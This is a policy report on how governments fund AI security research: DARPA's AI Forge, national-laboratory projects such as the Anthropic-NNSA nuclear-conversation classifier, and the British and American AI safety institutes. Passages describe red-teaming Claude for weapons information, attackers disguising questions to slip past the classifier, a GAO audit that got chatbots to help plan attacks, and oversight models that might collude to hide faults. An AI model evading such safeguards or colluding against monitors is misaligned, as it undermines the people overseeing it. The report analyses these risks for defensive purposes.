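The official reason for public funding is that industry neglects these problems because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". This is convincing for some of the challenges, since few private customers need an AI agent that can work with files at several levels of military secrecy without leaking anything between them, or one that meets the certification rules for weapons. It is less convincing for others. Banks and hospitals also want AI agents that resist attack and follow instructions, and a company whose agents do neither will lose customers. DARPA partly concedes this, as it hopes that early public research will persuade AI companies to invest in the same areas.

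The programme is designed to move quickly. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, had warned that slow official processes could leave federal work on AI assurance permanently behind. On 1 June, DARPA gave universities three weeks to describe what they could do and say whether they could sign a contract within 30 days of selection. Nearly 130 replied, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*.

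*About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, explains how the awards work. A university may submit one proposal of up to five pages on one challenge. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, passes the proposals to a governing council, which invites some teams to a pitch day and then picks the winners. Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each winning team, which then has 12 months to produce something it can demonstrate to the council.

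DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) had suggested awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the first cycle capped them at $1.5 million, including overheads. Teams also get computing and model access on top of that, with no fixed limit. Without this, a university would struggle to pay for work on frontier models out of $1.5 million. Teams should release their results under a permissive open-source licence. DARPA expects to make several awards a year, so most of the 129 institutions in the forum will get nothing. Finalists generally pay their own way to the pitch day.

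The first cycle had closed by late August, when the site still showed no active projects. By November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed a new agenda of nine challenges in four areas. The added area, AI assurance, carried over two subjects from the June report: how to check scientific results that are beyond human experts, and how to decide whether a system is still fit for its mission. Another challenge is keeping control of AI that does its own research and development.

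DARPA plans to revise the list every six months. That should stop it from funding problems that general-purpose models have already solved, a concern ARIA had about its own competition. But a project lasts a year, so a team may find halfway through that its challenge is no longer on the list. A year is also short for basic research; Purdue's MediFor project lasted six years, including its extensions to satellite images and scientific papers.

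As a slower alternative, Congress has authorised the defence secretary to set up National Security and Defense AI Institutes at universities that already do defence research, or at senior military colleges. Under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, funding would last five years and could be renewed once for another five, according to the copy of the provision in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 224 ("National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute")*, 2025). An institute could maintain data sets and test facilities, long-term work that deepfake detectors need. However, the law does not require the secretary to create any institutes, and it does not itself provide any money.

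### Letting AI companies help choose the questions

The 15 original challenges came largely from a workshop in January 2026. Eight frontier AI companies, which DARPA's report does not name, met chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies and agreed on what mattered most.

Involving the companies helps because they see how their models fail in everyday use, often long before anyone publishes a paper on it, and they can supply models and computing that universities lack. A company that helped choose a research question is also more likely to use the results. DARPA spent years looking for someone to adopt SemaFor's tools, whereas a company that builds frontier models could use a better inspection method on its next model.

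But the companies also have an interest in the answers. DARPA tells them that taking part lets them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. This means they can influence the tests that the government may later use to decide whether to buy their products, and a company would prefer tests it expects to pass. It might also steer universities away from awkward subjects, such as whether a current model is too unreliable for military use. And it might steer them towards research it would otherwise have paid for itself, which would reduce additionality.

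Companies may influence more than the research questions. According to NSF, universities, industry and government will "fund, guide and manage" the projects together. DARPA warned universities that company representatives might read the universities' descriptions of their capabilities. The August list of participants named 13 government bodies and no AI companies, so it is unclear whether any company has a vote on who wins. Academics who depend on a company for access to a model may also hesitate to publish embarrassing findings about that model.

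Some features of the programme limit these risks. The agencies' AI officers also had to agree to the challenges, and open-source licences stop any one company from keeping the results to itself. One of the June challenges asked researchers to trace failures without seeing inside the model, which would let outsiders investigate a product even if its maker objected.

DARPA could also, at little cost, publish which companies attended the workshop and which challenges each proposed, and reserve some awards for questions that no company had suggested. In the AI Cyber Challenge, it barred the companies that donated models from competing, and a similar rule could keep them from judging proposals that concern their own products.

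AI Forge's biggest weakness is how it judges results. Projects are demonstrated to the council that chose them, which is a much weaker check than MediFor's yearly tests, where NIST chose the material and scored the results. CAISI, which is part of NIST and already a partner in the programme, could run similar tests for AI Forge.

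## National laboratories: nuclear, biological and power-grid defences

AI Forge projects last a year, whereas national laboratories can work on a problem for decades. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, Gallo's 2026 report for Congress, states that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Long experience and access to secret data suit the laboratories to work on defences against nuclear weapons, new viruses and attacks on the power grid, but the secrecy also makes their results harder to check.

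### How a laboratory gets its money

Most of the laboratories' money comes from Department of Energy programmes. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), for instance, funds the weapons work at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Other agencies and companies can also hire a laboratory. The department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) gives the costs for each laboratory, excluding large construction projects.

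| Laboratory | Work for the Department of Energy | Work for others | Self-chosen research | Self-chosen projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | $3,823 million | $278 million | $227 million | 443 |
| Sandia | $3,438 million | $1,405 million | $265 million | 536 |
| Livermore | $2,546 million | $440 million | $177 million | 247 |
| Oak Ridge | $1,767 million | $360 million | $65 million | 217 |
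| All 17 laboratories | $19,679 million | $4,008 million | $1,007 million | 2,648 |

Laboratory directed research and development lets scientists try ideas that no customer has asked for. Every customer pays for it through a surcharge, which at Sandia averaged $5.48 per $100 of work in fiscal year 2025. The law requires the three nuclear weapons laboratories to set this share between 5% and 7%, and lets the others spend up to 6%. The department reviews every project before it starts. The average project cost about $380,000 that year, which is small compared with DARPA's programmes.

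A laboratory can also work with a company under a cooperative research and development agreement, the type of contract DARPA used with the companies that donated models to the AI Cyber Challenge. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and know-how, but it can't give the company money.

Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories, so federal limits on pay and hiring mostly do not apply to their scientists. Gallo explains that the government can give these contractors unusual access to its staff, buildings and data, including other companies' confidential information. In return, the laboratories must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. The firms' trade association, the Professional Services Council, wants more of this work opened to competition but accepts that the laboratories have test facilities its members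 lack.

### A filter for dangerous nuclear conversations

Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier that sorts conversations with the chatbot Claude into worrying and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email. The NNSA employs people who know which questions a bomb designer would need to ask, and Anthropic has the conversations in which somebody might ask them. The two had to work around limits on what they could share, because the agency cannot tell the company everything it knows and the company has promised its users privacy.

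Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started working together in April 2024. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude in a secure environment. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that a presidential memorandum in October 2024 told the Energy Department and other agencies to carry out such tests in classified settings.

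The NNSA then wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's staff to see it, and they used it to build the classifier. To test the classifier without using real conversations, Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated more like them, some dangerous and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the process.

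Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

Anthropic did not state what share of the test prompts were dangerous, but these three figures are enough to work it out. There were no false alarms, so every mistake was a missed dangerous prompt. The mistakes made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the dangerous ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been dangerous (3.8 ÷ 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of getting through 80 of them without a false alarm.

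As with bug finders, even a low rate of false alarms matters, because nearly all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If 20 out of 100,000 conversations were dangerous, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms.

The score may also overstate how well the classifier works. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the final test included prompts already used to improve the classifier, the classifier would do worse on new ones. A real attacker would also try to disguise the question.

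Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier raised false alarms about people who were only discussing current affairs. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was switched on. This result is more convincing than the synthetic test because the testers were not writing prompts for this classifier, but they were still Anthropic employees rather than people trying to build a bomb.

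The NNSA supplied testers and a list based on classified weapons knowledge, and Anthropic's staff built the classifier. Neither has published what the work cost. The case that it needed public support is unusually strong, because a private company could not lawfully compile such a list by itself. The list should also outlast the classifier, because a company can use it to build a new one when a better general-purpose model arrives. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other AI companies could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

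In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A week later, Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) reported that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

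The order did not stop Anthropic from running the classifier on its own service, but it is unclear whether the NNSA still helps to update the list. A defence that depends on one agency's secrets and one company's cooperation will become outdated if either withdraws.

### Redesigning antibodies that a virus has escaped

An antibody drug works by sticking to a particular part of a virus. If that part mutates, the drug can stop working, as happened to Evusheld, a treatment for people with weak immune systems, when the Omicron variants of the COVID-19 virus appeared in late 2021. Developing a replacement has typically taken years.

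The military is interested in the problem because soldiers may face new or deliberately altered viruses. The Defense Department's office for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence asked for a faster method, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Accelerating Drug Design with GUIDE* (2024). Livermore leads the GUIDE (Generative Unconstrained Intelligent Drug Engineering) research, working with Los Alamos, Sandia and other partners.

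The team started with the antibody from which one of Evusheld's two ingredients was derived, and looked for a version that worked against Omicron without losing its effect on the earlier Delta variant. Changing even a few of the amino acids that make up an antibody gives an enormous number of possible versions. The researchers used the known structures of the antibody and the virus to simulate how tightly a changed version would stick to the virus. A machine-learning program used the results to choose which versions to simulate next, so little supercomputer time went to unpromising ones. From more than 10¹⁷ possible designs, the researchers picked 376 to test in the laboratory.

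One of the redesigned antibodies could again block the first Omicron variants and also worked better against Delta. It protected mice against several strains, including a later Omicron variant that the team had not designed it for. The team published the results in *Nature* in May 2024. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Restoring the efficacy of COVID therapeutics* describes how its scientists helped validate the redesigned antibodies.

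This is the best evidence from any of the laboratory projects described here. The team tested physical antibodies against viruses, and other scientists can make the same molecule and repeat the experiment. But results in mice may not hold in people, and a company would still need to manufacture the antibody and run human trials before anyone could use it as a medicine. Faster design is also of limited use if testing, manufacturing and approval take as long as before. By the time the paper appeared, the first Omicron variants had been out of wide circulation for about two years.

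Daniel Faissol, who leads the GUIDE project at Livermore, described using it to strengthen antibodies before a virus escapes them in Medical Xpress' *Team develops computational approach to redesign antibodies for broader effectiveness* (2024). That would give drug makers a head start. Antibodies against mutations that might never appear are hard to sell commercially, so the government would have to pay for them, which is a reasonable use of public money.

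The total cost of GUIDE is not public. One known payment, reported by insideHPC (2023), is a $2.4 million subcontract that added to an earlier award to A-Alpha Bio, a Seattle company, for measuring how proteins stick to one another. Such measurements matter because public data on antibodies and their targets are sparse and inconsistent. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Innovating antibody design driven by artificial intelligence* identifies this problem in later work on designing antibodies from scratch. ARPA-H, the health agency that helped to pay for the AI Cyber Challenge, is funding that work.

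GUIDE's original design system was purpose-built and did not use a chatbot-style model. Two months after GUIDE's *Nature* paper, a university team published results from a more general approach. According to Stanford Engineering, the team combined a protein's three-dimensional structure with a language model trained on amino-acid sequences instead of text. The method found promising mutations in minutes and improved another COVID antibody's effect on the virus 25-fold.

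The two projects worked on different antibodies and had different aims, so the results don't show which method is better. They suggest that GUIDE's software was not the only way to get such an improvement. Data and laboratory testing are better candidates for lasting public investment than such software, because teams can use them with whatever model is best at the time.

### Watching the power grid

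Sandia's grid detector, griDNA, has stronger public evidence than most energy projects because the laboratory tried it at a working solar farm. The grid produces two kinds of data. Sensors report physical readings, such as voltage and frequency, 60 times a second, while computer messages between devices arrive irregularly. An attacker might send false readings that look plausible while the pattern of messages looks odd. A system that monitors only one kind of data could miss the attack.

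griDNA combines the two and passes them to an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers train it only on normal operation, so it rebuilds normal data well and unfamiliar data badly. A large error triggers an alert. This means that nobody has to collect examples of every possible attack, which would be impossible because serious attacks on the grid are rare. But unfamiliar data can also come from a storm or a newly installed battery, so the operator still has to work out what happened.

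The software runs on cheap single-board computers or on equipment the utility already has. Devices on the same network share their data and alerts, so the operator can see whether a problem is spreading. Utilities can also warn one another, but they exchange only results and alerts, which protects commercial information.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence* describes three stages of testing. The team first simulated attacks and physical faults on a computer model of a grid and its control system. It then put its software on real hardware connected to a simulation. Finally, it installed the devices at a solar farm belonging to the Public Service Company of New Mexico, under a cooperative research agreement.

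The solar farm supplied realistic data, but Sandia's account does not give a detection rate or the number of false alarms there. The number of false alarms matters most to a utility. A detector that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so even an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 86 false alarms a day at every site, and operators would soon ignore it.

Sandia paid for griDNA with money it can spend on research of its own choosing. The cost is not public, but Sandia's projects funded this way cost an average of about $495,000 in fiscal year 2025. The laboratory has filed for a patent and was looking for companies to deploy the system. R&D World lists the defence company Sierra Nevada Corporation among the co-developers, and the team has been testing griDNA on one of that company's existing security devices. The project has therefore reached field trials, but there is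 no public evidence that a utility relies on it.

griDNA can detect a problem but cannot work out exactly where on the grid it started. Another Sandia project, C2E2, tries to do both with help from a large language model. The Energy Department's cybersecurity office has funded it since 2024, and again the sum is not public.

To locate an attack, software needs to know how hundreds of devices are connected. Engineers used to spend about two months preparing this data by hand. C2E2 instead gives a language model a text description of the devices, their connections and their readings. The language model turns this into clean data for a smaller, specialised model, which decides whether there is an attack and where. Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* (2026) reports 85% accuracy with the hand-prepared data and 95% with the new method, which takes a couple of hours to train.

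The saving in labour is impressive, but accuracy is a poor measure for rare events. If 5% of the test data came from attacks, a program that always answered "normal" would also be 95% accurate but catch none of them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Using words to look for glitches* describes a simulated test on a hypothetical network of 45 rooftop solar systems and 19 electric vehicles. The team had not yet tried the method with a utility and was still studying how often the language model invents data, which could produce a false alarm or hide an attack.

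Together, the two projects suggest a sensible way to divide the work between small purpose-built detectors and large general-purpose models. A detector can sit beside a solar inverter, read 60 measurements a second and keep working if the internet connection fails. A large model would be expensive to run continuously at every such site, but it can do the slow preparation beforehand, and engineers can replace it when a better one appears.

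### Testing AI at Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Center for Artificial Intelligence Security Research studies how attackers can make AI systems fail. Its best-documented product is a tool called Photon. According to the laboratory's *Photon framework scales AI vulnerability discovery*, Photon runs many attack scenarios at once on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, which greatly speeds up work that used to take researchers a great deal of specialised effort.

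Few universities could run tests on that scale, although the largest AI companies could. Public funding is most likely to support work that would not otherwise happen where a model handles secret data or controls government equipment that outsiders cannot examine. The laboratories themselves are becoming an example. *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (Dille, 2026) reported in December that the Energy Department was already using AI agents across them, alongside the Genesis Mission, its wider effort to apply AI to science. A better measure of success than speed alone would be how many serious weaknesses Photon found that ordinary testing had missed, and how many of those the developers then fixed.

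### What secrecy costs

GUIDE is easier to judge than the nuclear classifier because its main result is a molecule that other laboratories can test. The classifier's list of warning signs has to stay private, since an attacker who had it could write questions that avoid those signs. Sandia has a similar reason for not publishing every attack its detectors miss. This secrecy may be justified, but it means the public has to rely mainly on the people who built the systems to say how well they work.

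The government evaluates the contractors every year, and outsiders can read some of the results. The Department of Energy's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) praises Livermore's contractor for a cancer drug candidate developed with AI and supercomputers. It mentions favourable laboratory tests but gives no figures by which to judge the claim. In the department's *SNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026), a sentence about Sandia's national security work names one satellite instrument, but officials have removed the rest of the sentence.

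Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, sued the NNSA in 2012 to obtain the reports, and the agency then began releasing them. In 2019 it went back to publishing only short summaries, but it later resumed fuller publication. The group opposes nuclear weapons production and is not neutral about the laboratories, but Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has also been worried. Gallo notes that GAO has classed the Energy Department's contract management as a high risk for waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s. GAO narrowed the warning in 2009, but it still covers the NNSA's major contracts and projects.

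Since 2002, the department has relied increasingly on information that the laboratories collect about themselves. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration warned it to make sure that these self-monitoring systems could catch problems early. The same year, three think tanks from across the political spectrum argued that officials were checking too many small decisions, which delayed research and raised its cost. An independent test of a project's finished system would address both concerns, because it would show whether the project worked, and officials would not have to approve each step.

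The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept claims about AI on "institutional faith". A laboratory that did not help build the nuclear classifier could test it with its own secret prompts, including disguised ones, and publish only the detection and false-alarm rates. GAO could do something similar. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November 2026 GAO investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help them develop detailed plans for attacks. The audit covered the chatbots' safeguards in general and did not score the nuclear classifier, but it shows that outside investigators can test such safeguards and report failures publicly.

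Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the missing budgets. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the total cost of griDNA or GUIDE, but Congress and the public could use it to compare these projects with other ways of protecting the grid or preparing for a pandemic.

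## Government safety institutes: British grants and the American testing centre

Safety institutes test AI models all year round, unlike GAO, which tests chatbots' safeguards occasionally. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also gives outside researchers grants to develop new defences. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has much less money and spends it mainly on testing.

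### The British institute's budget and staff

AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 analysis by the AI policy publication Transformer. CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, which would put AISI's annual budget at a little under $90 million, or roughly £65 million. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

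The British government spends about $1.8 trillion a year and the US federal government about $7 trillion, so the United States would have to spend about $350 million a year to match a British budget of $90 million as a share of total government spending. That would be more than 20 times what CAISI had in 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the matching figure at $850 million a year, which looks too high.

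AISI also has more influence inside its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director.

### Grants for systemic risks and AI security

AISI's oldest scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, pays for research on the risks that arise when whole sectors depend on AI. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives financial markets, healthcare and energy grids as the main examples. If most banks used the same model to judge risk, for instance, one error could lead them all to sell the same assets on the same day. Testing the model at a single bank would not reveal this problem. The institute chose 20 projects and has closed the scheme to new applicants.

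The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 and offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. It covers subjects such as cyberattacks, misuse of AI and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Applicants start with a short expression of interest. If AISI likes the idea, one of its researchers sponsors the project and helps the applicant write a full proposal. AISI aims to shortlist ideas within two to four weeks, allows about two weeks for the full proposal, and decides within another four, so an applicant could have an answer in about ten weeks.

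American law would probably class such an award as a cooperative agreement, because officials stay closely involved. A sponsor can steer a project towards something AISI needs, such as a method it could use in its own tests. The drawback is that AISI then judges a proposal that one of its own staff helped to write.

AISI looks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". Few funders state this criterion so directly, but every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it, and AISI would find the claim hard to check. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on agreed milestones. A small nonprofit may struggle to cover a month of salaries while it waits, though a university can do so easily.

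### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest scheme funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. The UK government announced the scheme, called the Alignment Project, in July 2025, backed by more than £15 million (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). It offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in computing credits from Amazon Web Services, and, for researchers who wanted to start a company, introductions to private investors.

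The first round received over 800 applications. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the funders awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was therefore about £450,000, and roughly one application in 13 succeeded.

The government wanted research on how to keep AI systems aligned with human goals as they become more capable, and open to human oversight. This is difficult largely because people may have to supervise a system with more knowledge than they have. For example, a manager might have to decide whether a 100,000-line program written by a model is safe to use. The manager could not read it all, but a second model could look for faults and point out the few lines that matter.

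Researchers could test this by hiding known faults in programs and counting how many the manager finds with and without the second model's help. They would then repeat the test with a stronger model writing the program, to see whether the method still works when the gap in ability grows. They would also need to check whether the two models ever cooperate to hide a fault. Each version takes thousands of model queries, so the project offers computing as well as money.

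A method like this should stay useful longer than a deepfake detector, because researchers can apply it to newer models. It could still fail once models become good enough to fool the critic. The companies that build frontier models are best placed to test this, and an alignment method does little good unless they use it. AISI's alignment researchers support the projects throughout, and because AISI already works with these companies, that support could help get the methods adopted.

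The first round of the Alignment Project was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the largest charitable funder of such work, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The round was worth about three times that, although some of its grants may run for more than a year. It was less than half the size of ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA also funds the Alignment Project, and Nora Ammann hoped the two programmes would work together on mathematical assurances for advanced AI.

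The money grew as more funders joined. The original group included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canada's AI Safety Institute and several charitable funders. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and three more private funders joined later. AISI's list of funders omits how much each one gave, so it is unclear how much of the £27 million came from British taxpayers. This makes it hard to tell what Britain's own contribution achieved, or how much the project would shrink if the companies left.

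AISI has closed applications and considers a similar programme in 2026 "unlikely", though it expects to run other academic grants. It gives no reason on the project's website. Workload may be one reason, since AISI's alignment team is supposed to support more than 60 projects while also doing its own research. A single round is an awkward way to build up a field. The project tried to attract mathematicians, computer scientists and cognitive scientists who were new to alignment, and a university will hesitate to hire people for a new subject without knowing whether more money will follow.

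### What CAISI does with its money

Congress set aside at least $55 million for AI work at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in fiscal year 2026. Up to $10 million of this was to go to CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. It spread the loan over two years, bringing its funding to about $15 million in 2026.

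For 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that almost all the increase would pay for testing. About $11 million would go to rapid tests of new American and foreign models, and $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The money would create 34 posts, including AI evaluation scientists and specialists in cyberattacks.

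NIST proposes to judge the increase by how many test reports CAISI publishes. It expects eight reports in 2027 with the extra money and four without, and by 2030, 12 with it and five without. The extra $16 million would therefore produce four more reports in the first year, at $4 million each. Reports are easy to count, but the count gives Congress very little information because it doesn't measure whether anyone read a report or whether it led a company to fix a dangerous flaw.

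*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the request at $28 million instead of $27 million, apparently because it counts an inflation adjustment of about $1 million twice. CAISI's $10 million, the adjustment and the $16 million increase add up to $27 million, which is also the total in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

### What a full testing centre would cost

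The Institute for Progress estimated what CAISI would need to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. It worked out how many people each task would take and compared the result with AISI and other testing organisations. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year and could run basic tests for the most serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An "equipped" CAISI would cost $84 million and could test more models more often, work closely with the intelligence agencies, and help set up a centre where banks and utilities could share warnings about AI-enabled attacks.

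| Work in the $84 million version | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing results and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing | About $32 million |

Salaries account for most of this cost. The think tank assumed about $350,000 per person, including benefits and office costs. It added 10% for other overheads, then 10% for contracts and 8% for computing on top of that. On those assumptions, the larger version would employ about 185 people and the smaller one about 57.

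The Institute for Progress seems optimistic about how long CAISI's tests would last. It expects them to go "many years" before they need major updates, so that CAISI could hire many engineers at the start and later move them to other work. But models became too capable for AISI's first network simulations, then solved the hardest of the replacements within months. A testing centre may have to keep building harder tests for as long as models keep improving, and it would then need to keep those engineers on testing.

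The estimate also comes from an organisation that wants CAISI to grow. The Institute for Progress signed a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that asked Congress to give NIST and CAISI more money. The other 25 signatories included universities, AI safety groups and a software trade association. Still, the administration's request of $27 million is very close to the think tank's smaller figure. The administration prepared its request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, and the think tank argues that those models made the larger version necessary.

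### Bills in Congress

No law yet establishes CAISI or defines its job, so a future administration could close it fairly easily. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

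Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million in an amendment he later withdrew. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that stops committees from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill would authorise $7 million a year less than the administration had requested for 2027. It would not itself provide any money, because it is only an authorisation.

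A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would also authorise $100 million. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing private auditors of AI models. Frontier companies would have to employ a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. The draft would also override many state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed that provision, and their opposition nearly ended the draft's chances in the current Congress.

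Some members have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Energy, State or defence department. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, which could conflict with telling a successful American company that its model is unsafe. The Energy Department already has secret data, supercomputers and laboratories that test AI, but moving CAISI there could make more of its work secret.

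| Proposal or budget for CAISI | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| 2026 appropriation and loan | About $15 million |
| House Science Committee's bill | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million |
| Administration's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| Institute for Progress, equipped version | $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

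### The 2027 appropriation

Fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026, but by early December Congress had not passed the bill that funds NIST. The House Appropriations Committee approved the House version by 32 votes to 28 in May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). This version would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes, which include CAISI, from $843.9 million to $725.4 million.

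The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill on 12 November. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for the whole of NIST but gives no figure for CAISI. The Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for science funding, finds in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* that the Senate kept most civilian research budgets close to their 2026 levels.

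If NIST's total budget shrinks, a larger CAISI will leave less money for other research. The administration's request would cut NIST's biotechnology work from $57 million to $38 million and its cybersecurity and privacy work from $88 million to $85 million. Both areas also help to protect the public, so some of CAISI's extra money would come from other defensive work.

A continuing resolution was funding the government until 11 December. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported that another was the most likely outcome. The White House had suggested extending funding until 31 March, but some Democrats preferred February. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the extension with the annual defence policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund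 Military*). The two sides still disagreed about military spending and the war with Iran.

Continuing resolutions generally keep agencies at their existing funding levels, which for CAISI means up to $10 million a year. Its loan covered only 2025 and 2026. Unless CAISI has some of the loan left or NIST finds more money elsewhere, it may have about a third less than last year, just as models are becoming much better at cyberattacks. Obernolte's bill has little time left, because it will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January.

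### How the White House sidelined CAISI

CAISI has problems besides funding. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The administration later restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer found that CAISI's tests had little influence on these decisions, even though its staff include some of the strongest technical experts in the government.

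In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Two months earlier, it had asked Congress to judge the centre by how many assessments it published. An executive order on 2 June had directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' skill at cyberattacks.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish its findings where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI had found serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that businesses could use such findings to avoid unsafe products. Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together, which would allow the government to keep the dangerous details secret and still publish the rest.

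### Company money and independence

Anthropic and OpenAI help fund the Alignment Project, and AISI tests both companies' models. An institute that hopes for another donation might delay an embarrassing report or describe a flaw more gently. The project's advisers include Zico Kolter, a professor who sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. As with AI Forge, companies might also steer research away from awkward subjects.

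In the project's defence, the companies' money goes to outside researchers, not to the AISI staff who test models. The companies also contribute computing power and knowledge of their own models. The project has more than a dozen funders, including three governments, so no single company should be able to control it. Its advisers include academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

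OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This shows that AISI still looks for faults in its funders' products and that the funders admit to some of them. The reports cannot show whether AISI found other faults that the companies left out.

AISI depends on the companies for access to their models, which is more important than grants. It has no direct regulatory powers, so a company that disliked its findings could refuse to let it test the next model. A legal right to test models would largely solve this problem, which would remain even if AISI refused the donations. Disclosure and keeping companies out of decisions about their own products, the remedies that would suit AI Forge, would make the donations themselves less worrying.

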